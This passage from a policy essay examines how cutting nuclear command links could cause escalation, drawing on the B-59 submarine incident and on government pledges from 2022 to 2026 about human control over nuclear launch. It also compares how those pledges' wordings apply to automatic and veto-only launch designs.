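The attackers in the link-cutting game want either a nuclear strike or a nuclear war. A country fighting a conventional war may cut nuclear links while wanting to avoid both. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes how this could happen. Some warning, communication and intelligence systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and non-nuclear weapons can increasingly reach them, even in space or far from the fighting. In a war between the United States and China or Russia, each side would have good military reasons to attack the other's shared systems. Over time, one or both could badly damage the other's nuclear command without intending to. Acton includes attacks on American systems, a danger that he says scholars had barely considered since the Cold War.

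*Escalation through Entanglement* describes two causes of escalation besides the familiar fear of losing one's weapons. In misinterpreted warning, the target takes the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. In the damage-limitation window, the target sees that it will soon lose the systems it needs to strike the enemy's nuclear forces and limit the harm they could do. If it wants that option, it feels pressure to act while it can.

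Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, think such fears are exaggerated. They call "use it or lose it" false logic and point out that countries have often used dual-purpose systems in war without causing nuclear escalation. They also think these systems may help deterrence. The wargame partly supports their view, since vulnerable teams held back. The historical record offers limited reassurance, because no two of the largest nuclear powers have fought a long conventional war against each other.

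Their argument also depends on the default. A leader whose links are failing can decide that losing a weapon is better than starting a nuclear war. A system that launches when contact fails gives no one the chance to weigh those two outcomes. In the link-cutting game, a conventional strike on a shared link would count as an innocent outage, because it is not part of a nuclear attack. Such strikes would also be most common in the kind of crisis that would lead a government to switch the system on.

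### B-59

In the best-known case of a nuclear-armed crew cut off under pressure, the adversary had limited aims. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft hunted the Soviet diesel submarine B-59, commanded by Valentin Savitsky, to make it surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. Savitsky therefore already had some authority to use it when he lost contact.

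Witnesses disagree about what nearly led Savitsky to use the torpedo on October 27, 1962. The most dramatic version comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes about four hours of explosions against the hull, heat of 45 to 60 degrees Celsius, and officers fainting from bad air. He says Savitsky, unable to reach the General Staff, shouted, "Maybe the war has already started up there," and ordered the torpedo made ready.

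Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was also on board, and popular accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. In his only known public statement, which the National Security Archive published in English in 2022, he says the dangerous moment came at night, when the submarine was on the surface. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights and fired more than 300 shells. He says that a captain might have dived by instinct and believed he was at war, but he never says that Savitsky gave an order to use the torpedo. Drawing on a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, Peace News retells the memories of two more men on board, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov.

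| Witness | Where he was | Where the crisis happened | Why nobody fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | On board, not on the conning tower | Underwater | Savitsky calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and surfaced |
| Arkhipov | On the conning tower | On the surface | It became clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine |
| Ryurik Ketov | Commanding another submarine | On the surface | A signals officer blocked the stairway, and Arkhipov saw the Americans signalling and called Savitsky back |
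| Leonenko and Mikhailov | On board, not on the conning tower | First underwater, then again on the surface | Savitsky changed his mind underwater; on the surface Arkhipov saw an American apology and stopped the preparations |

Ketov says Savitsky's command never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, but in the version Peace News retells, preparations had begun and the crew afterwards closed the torpedo tube doors. The sources also disagree on whether the crew could have recognized the explosions as signals. Washington had told the Soviet foreign ministry that its ships would use harmless charges to ask submarines to surface. The Soviet commanders later said they never received this message, but Peace News says B-59 did. Even a crew that had the message might have doubted it. Another account from the National Security Archive reports that an American officer admitted his men had put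 real hand grenades in toilet roll tubes so that they would explode beside the hull.

The accounts differ on how much the loss of contact mattered. In Orlov's, Savitsky thought the war had begun partly because he couldn't reach Moscow. In the versions set on the surface, the searchlights and gunfire would have alarmed even a captain who was in contact with Moscow, though days without contact probably made Savitsky's alarm worse. The case is therefore decent evidence that isolation makes a frightened commander more likely to assume the worst, but weak evidence of how much more likely.

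The Savitsky incident is useful evidence about defaults. In every version, there was at least one more human step between Savitsky's anger and a launch. Two other officers would reportedly have had to confirm his order, and in Ketov's version the order didn't get through because a man was stuck on a stairway, so the submarine held fire. If the torpedo had been set to fire when the submarine lost contact with Moscow, it would have been launched before anyone reached that stairway.

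### Making the cut less useful

Extra links are the most promising remedy because they help under every default. In the link-cutting game, suppose more links and command posts raised the chance of retaliation from 10 to 25 percent after a cut. A strike against default-to-hold would then be worth −5 to the attacker instead of +10, so the attacker would not strike. The defender's losses under default-to-hold would fall to zero in all four rows, and holding would be the best choice whatever the attacker wanted. A command system can therefore deter an attack without being certain to survive it, as long as the enemy can't be confident of silencing it.

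In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from network theory. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can bring down much of it, which tempts an attacker. If the network has many small hubs with several routes between them, the attacker can't be sure what a cut would achieve. Spare routes can't fully solve the problem, because governments deliberately let only a few people order a launch. More complex networks also produce more confusing faults, and she thinks the most likely danger is false data that makes officers distrust everything they receive. Extra links don't protect against false data, because they can carry it too.

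Separating nuclear from conventional links, the obvious answer to Acton, makes an accidental hit less likely, but an attacker then knows exactly which network to aim at. Schneider considers separate networks the most resilient if they have many routes, and the most tempting to a deliberate attacker if they have few.

Governments could also promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems. Deep Cuts' *"Hacking" Away at Risks at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (2022) calls for formal recognition of the danger and for unilateral and cooperative steps. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) is a joint study of the problem by Chinese and Western specialists. Lindsay is sceptical of arms control for cyber operations because governments that rely on deception would have to promise not to use it. Schneider and colleagues add that nobody could verify such a pledge,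 and the behaviour of players in their wargame shows how strong the temptation to break it would be.

A pledge not to attack nuclear links would not stop a country that had already decided on a nuclear strike, or a terrorist who had not signed it. It could help with the enemy Acton describes, who is fighting a conventional war and would rather leave those links alone. But that enemy has to know which links are nuclear, and a government that lists them gives a target list to anyone who breaks the pledge. A pledge covering only a few systems that both sides can already identify, such as missile-warning satellites, would reveal less.

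The third remedy is a loss-of-contact rule, under which a system that loses contact with its operator returns to hold. This is usually sensible for an armed drone. An enemy that jams the drone saves one target, and the drone kills nobody by mistake. But the same rule lets an enemy open a gap in the defence by jamming an interceptor battery's communications. A commander could make an exception for ballistic missiles, but that would depend on the software identifying them correctly, and in 2003 interference produced a false ballistic missile track for a Patriot crew.

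If a nuclear force returns to hold whenever contact fails, a saboteur no longer gains by cutting the link, but an enemy again gains by destroying the leadership. A narrower rule would pass authority to others only after both silence and a confirmed nuclear explosion, and would take it back as soon as contact returned. Eisenhower's instructions had a similar limit. But this rule gives an enemy a new reason to interfere, because a forged message that the government is back would remove the authority of the officers who had taken over. The message that restores the hold therefore needs authentication as strict as a launch order's.

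## What governments have promised about human control of nuclear launch

Governments could remove much of the danger of a cut link by promising that no nuclear weapon will launch because a person said nothing. The best-known official statements are worded differently, and most promise some form of "human control". That phrase rules out a machine that starts a nuclear war entirely by itself, but it may not rule out one that a leader switched on in advance, or one that a person can only veto.

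### Four texts from 2022 to 2024

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. That October, the Biden administration promised in its Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of American nuclear policy, to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

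Both texts cover more than the decision itself. "Informing" includes the warning data that reach a leader, and "executing" includes everything between the order and the launch.

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower text, which affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It does not cover the sensors that report an attack or the machinery that carries out an order. It was still an important step, because China committed itself in writing alongside its main rival.

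A month later Congress put a related principle into law. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 makes it American policy that the use of artificial intelligence should not compromise three nuclear safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The third is the closest any of these texts comes to default-to-hold, since a person who does nothing has not taken a positive action.

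None of the four commitments is hard to abandon. A new administration can replace a posture review, and there is no penalty for breaking the two joint statements. Section 1638 is a law, but Congress wrote it as a statement of policy about what "should not" happen.

### The vote on resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly tried to extend the principle to every nuclear-armed state. On December 1, 2025, it adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

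No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, writing in January 2026 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarize the reasons that several of these governments gave:

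- Russia called it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves.
- The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command.
- China's reasons for abstaining were similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states.
- Pakistan thought the text ignored risks outside command systems, and overlooked how differently nuclear states run those systems and how much they disclose about them.

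Nobody on this list defended automatic launch. The American, British and French complaint is accurate, because the preamble mentions AI's opportunities only as an aid to disarmament, for example in verification. But the resolution's demand is close to what the three countries had already promised in 2022. The preamble cites that promise, though only as French and British policy. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear states wanted to stop a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. Their suspicion is consistent with the resolution's paragraph on publishing policies, which would require a government to explain publicly how its human control works.

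The votes on a second resolution support this reading for France and Britain. The Assembly adopted this broader resolution on military AI the same day by 167 to 5, and neither country opposed it or abstained. The United States voted against both resolutions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's warning about "centralized control over a critical technology", but the delegation was explaining its vote on the broader resolution, so the quotation is poor evidence of American views on nuclear launch.

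India moved a little further in October 2026. Its delegate Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, told the Assembly's disarmament committee on October 19 that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times (2026). The newspaper describes this as support for a human in the loop, but the quoted statement is a weaker commitment, because a prime minister who chose a response years earlier would also satisfy it. The difference matters particularly to India because it has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, so its leaders expect to decide after an attack, when they may be dead or out of contact.

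The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session. In 2025 the disarmament committee approved the draft on November 6, by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly voted less than four weeks later. A follow-up resolution on the same timetable would reach the full Assembly at the start of December 2026. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, argues that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit what this process can do. A second vote with the same split would support that view.

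### Shenzhen, November 2026

Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and the two governments gave different accounts of what they had settled about AI.

The American account comes from the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Cyprus Mail's *Trump and Xi agreed that military AI decisions ‘should involve humans’* (2026) also reports a third version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

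The Chinese account is much less detailed. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own remark, not as an agreement between the two men, and mentions neither weapons nor nuclear launch.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described, so there is no text to settle the difference. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that the White House did not answer a request for comment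 before publication.

Bessent's versions also differ slightly from one another. Taken literally, "any military decisions" would cover interceptor batteries in automatic mode, which the United States has used for decades and is unlikely to have agreed to give up in Shenzhen. "Major military actions" is more believable and would surely include a nuclear launch. Until either government publishes something, the 2024 wording remains the firmer commitment between the two countries, although Bessent's account covers more kinds of weapon.

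Later the same day, Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a joint declaration. Their governments published similar versions, which differ mainly in the order of names (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). None of the clauses described by Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, covers AI or who may order a launch. They concern UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials and nuclear war. The leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1985 and the five permanent members of the Security Council repeated in January 2022. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but according to Croucher it has no date, venue or agenda. Putin conceded afterwards that nobody would have to comply with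 the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Russia's position

Russia's published nuclear doctrine, in both its 2020 and 2024 versions, gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russian officers have publicly confirmed that Perimeter is on duty, and Putin has endorsed the statement that a nuclear war must never be fought.

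The preamble of resolution 80/23 cites statements by China, the United States, France and Britain that tie the decision to a human when machines are involved, and urges others to make similar ones. These are four of the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes. Russia, the fifth, has made no such statement. Its doctrine gives the decision to the president, but this does not rule out an automatic launch, because a president who switches on an automatic system has, in a sense, taken the decision himself.

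Russia's silence is not evidence that Perimeter launches by itself. If duty officers in a bunker make the final choice, as most accounts say, Russia could sign the Biden–Xi wording without changing anything. It may prefer to say nothing because uncertainty about Perimeter gives NATO planners another reason not to try a decapitation strike, or because it wants something in return. The argument that nuclear states should discuss the subject first is compatible with either motive.

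### Testing the words on four designs

A promise is only useful here if it rules something out. The four designs below cover the main ways a response could go ahead without a fresh order from a national leader:

- a fully automatic launcher, which a leader switches on in a crisis and which then judges from its sensors whether an attack has begun and fires, with nobody able to stop it;
- Perimeter as most accounts describe it, with duty officers making the final decision;
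- letters of last resort, in which a leader's sealed instructions reach a submarine commander;
- a veto-only system, which fires when its window closes unless a person objects.

The table applies each wording to each design as if the state that made the promise owned it.

| Wording | Fully automatic launcher | Perimeter | Letters of last resort | Veto-only system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Rules it out | Unclear | Allows it | Rules it out |
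| US, British and French statement, 2022 | Rules it out | Unclear | Allows it | Unclear |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Unclear | Allows it | Allows it | Unclear |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Rules it out if it uses AI | Allows it | Allows it | Rules it out if it uses AI |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Rules it out | Allows it | Allows it | Unclear |
| India, October 2026 | Unclear | Allows it | Allows it | Unclear |
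| Bessent's account, November 2026 | Rules it out if it uses AI | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

These are judgements, and a government's lawyers could contest several of them, most easily those in the veto-only column. A person with a stop button clearly has some control and is "involved", so Bessent's wording permits the design. "In the loop" would normally exclude it, but the posture review does not define the phrase. India's wording is harder to classify, because someone who froze in front of the screen has not taken a decision, but the official who set the system up to fire without an answer arguably has.

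Perimeter may not meet the standard in the two 2022 texts, because they cover how a launch decision is informed and carried out as well as the decision itself. Perimeter's sensors and link checks help inform the officers' choice, and its command rockets can launch missiles without the missile crews. Under a strict reading, a person would be needed at each of those points, while under a lenient one the officers in the bunker would be enough.

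The "if it uses AI" entries matter because a promise about AI would not cover a dead-man launcher that works without it. Mennesson and Harjani define AI in nuclear command as systems trained on large datasets, not systems that follow programmed rules. By that definition, a dead-man launcher needs no AI, since it could consist of light sensors, pressure gauges, a timer and a few lines of ordinary code. Soviet engineers drew up such a system long before language models existed. The first demand in resolution 80/23 covers all nuclear command systems, but no government that has one voted for it.

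### A decision made beforehand

The Biden–Xi wording doesn't specify when the human has to decide, so it doesn't rule out a fully automatic launcher. Lowther and McGiffin use similar reasoning to defend their automatic mode, pointing to the choices the president makes in peacetime. On their view, a launch in automatic mode would still be under human control even if the president were asleep.

When Britain joined the 2022 statement, its submarines were carrying letters that a prime minister had written in the first days in office, so it must consider a decision made before an attack compatible with human control. Most people who would object to an automatic launcher would probably accept the letters, or at least see them as much less dangerous.

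The two designs differ in the steps that follow the leader's choice, which the single word "decision" hides:

| Design | Who chooses the response? | Who judges that an attack has happened? | Who releases the weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic launcher | The leader, beforehand | The machine | The machine |
| Perimeter, in most accounts | The duty officers, once the leaders have switched it on | Sensors, then the duty officers | The duty officers |
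| Letters of last resort | The prime minister, beforehand, or the commander if the letter leaves it open | The commander and crew | The commander and crew |
| Veto-only system | The leader, beforehand, or the machine | The machine, unless a person objects | The machine, unless a person objects |

Under Britain's letters of last resort, a submarine commander still has to conclude that Britain has been destroyed and then act. The commander could notice that radio broadcasts have resumed or that the evidence is inconsistent. An automatic launcher also carries out a choice made in advance, but nobody can question its sensors. In 1979 and 1983, people's doubts about the warnings kept false alarms from escalating.

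A promise worded around the middle and right-hand columns would separate the designs properly. A government could promise that no nuclear weapon will launch unless a person who has examined the evidence of an attack gives a positive order. That rule would let Britain keep its letters of last resort, and it would let Russia keep Perimeter if a launch requires the duty officers to act, rather than merely allowing them to object. It would prohibit Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode and every veto-only system. It would allow Winnefeld's delayed response, because the president gives an order after the warning, although a critic could fairly question how much evidence a president can examine in six minutes.

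A promise worded this way can require a human to act, but it can't guarantee that they use judgement. "Examined the evidence" could come to mean a glance at a screen, and people who trust a machine too much will approve what it shows them.

### The Pentagon's directive and Congress

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It sets no fixed level, and it permits weapons that fire unless a supervisor stops them.

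The directive generally exempts semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator selects, from the special review by senior officials. Military planners choose the targets of nuclear missiles long before a war, so a system that controlled only when to launch at those targets could arguably count as semi-autonomous, even if nobody could stop it. Pentagon lawyers might answer that planners are not operators, and the posture review and section 1638 would still be obstacles. But the directive by itself is aimed at machines that select their own targets, which a dead-man launcher need not do.

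The June 2026 presidential memorandum set a September 3 deadline for updating the policy. To close the gap, a revision would have to add a rule about what a weapon does when its operator is silent, not just change the definitions of autonomy. On September 30, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build up the military's AI and drones.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act in June 2026. The bill and a companion bill on training are meant to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI. Frudd reported on November 22 that neither had passed. The most promising route for such a measure is the annual defence act, the route section 1638 took. Kelly sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which drafts the Senate's version of that act.

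Requiring responsibility is different from requiring control. A law can name the officer who answers for a launch without requiring that officer to do anything before it happens. A commander who set a system to automatic and went to sleep would be fully responsible for the result. If Congress wants to exclude default-to-launch, "positive human actions" is the better phrase to build on, and it is already in statute.

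### Checking a promise

Arms control treaties usually limit things that inspectors can count. New START, which expired in February 2026, capped the deployed strategic missiles, bombers and warheads of the United States and Russia. A default is a line of code, a switch or a paragraph in a procedure manual, so two identical silos could have opposite defaults and an inspector counting them would not see the difference.

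Timing also makes these promises hard to verify. Perimeter reportedly stays off until a crisis, and Lowther and McGiffin's system would normally run in manual mode. An inspector who visited either system outside a crisis could truthfully report that nothing would launch without an order. The government could then change the setting once a crisis began, when no inspector would be there.

Tests reveal little more about who decides to launch. American tracking of the 1984 Perimeter test, for example, could not show whether a person had ordered the first launch. Reliable information has come mostly from defectors, retired officers and opened archives, much of it years late.

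Governments also have good reasons not to open their command networks to foreign experts, since doing so would show those experts where to break in. Mennesson and Harjani note that nuclear states are reluctant to disclose anything about these systems, and resolution 80/23 allows for this by asking them to inform other states voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". Distrust between the United States and China adds to the difficulty. Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Associated Press that governments have little incentive to restrict their own capabilities if they doubt that a competitor will do the same.

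A short calculation shows how little an unverified pledge can prove. Suppose a rival puts the chance that a country has a secret automatic launcher at 20 percent. Suppose also that 90 percent of countries without such a launcher would sign a pledge of human control, and that 80 percent of countries with one would sign too, since signing costs them nothing. After the country signs, the rival should lower its estimate only to

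(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9),

which is about 18 percent. If the pledge came with checks that frightened off all but 10 percent of the countries with something to hide, the same signature would lower the estimate to under 3 percent. All the figures are invented, but the lesson holds for any similar ones. A signature is informative only if it is harder for a cheat to give than for an honest government.

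The pledges still give government officials a text to cite when somebody proposes an automatic system. Belyakov's opponents in Moscow might have used such a text in 1985. The pledges also make the consequences worse for a government caught breaking them. But they can't do much to calm an adversary in a crisis, which is when the default matters.

Physical measures are easier to verify. If a government stores warheads apart from its missiles, no software setting can launch a nuclear weapon by mistake, and inspectors can check where the warheads are. Since 1998, India has sponsored a resolution calling for nuclear weapons to be taken off hair-trigger alert. Countries that depend on submarines at sea cannot store warheads separately, because the submarines' missiles have to carry them, and separate storage is unattractive to any country that fears a surprise attack.

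### From principle to safeguards

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that would turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA after the Shenzhen meeting that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. He also wants specialists to work out concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, before a disaster happens.

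Both proposals depend on someone filling in the details. The wordings that fail the test above suggest what an agreement would have to specify:

1. The person who must judge that an attack has happened, and the evidence that person must see.
2. The effect of silence. If nobody gives a positive, authenticated order, the weapons hold.
3. The conditions under which authority passes to someone else, and how it returns once contact is restored.
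4. The systems it covers, whether or not they use AI.

Governments could adopt the second and fourth items without giving up much secrecy, since neither reveals where a command post is or how its communication links run. The third is harder because a country that published its conditions for handing over authority would show an enemy how to trigger or prevent the handover. Private exchanges between two governments might be safer than public doctrine, although each would still have to trust what the other said.

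The sharpest disagreement would be over the second item. For the United States, Britain and France, it would mostly put existing practice in writing. A country that expects its command system to collapse in the first minutes of a war might see it as a promise not to retaliate. Such a government could accept the rule if authority passed to surviving officers and missiles could be launched only on their order, but only if it trusted them to give that order. The Soviet commanders who wanted a computer to launch the missiles did not trust surviving officers to do so.

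The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised is the obvious place to start. It would meet part of Russia's objection to the UN resolution, that nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said the three countries would stay in touch at working level. The dialogue would leave out Britain and France, whose 2022 formula covers more than China's, and India, which has just made its own statement. Reactions to the declaration were lukewarm. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "a reasonable down payment on stability". Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but said "we need much more than rhetoric".
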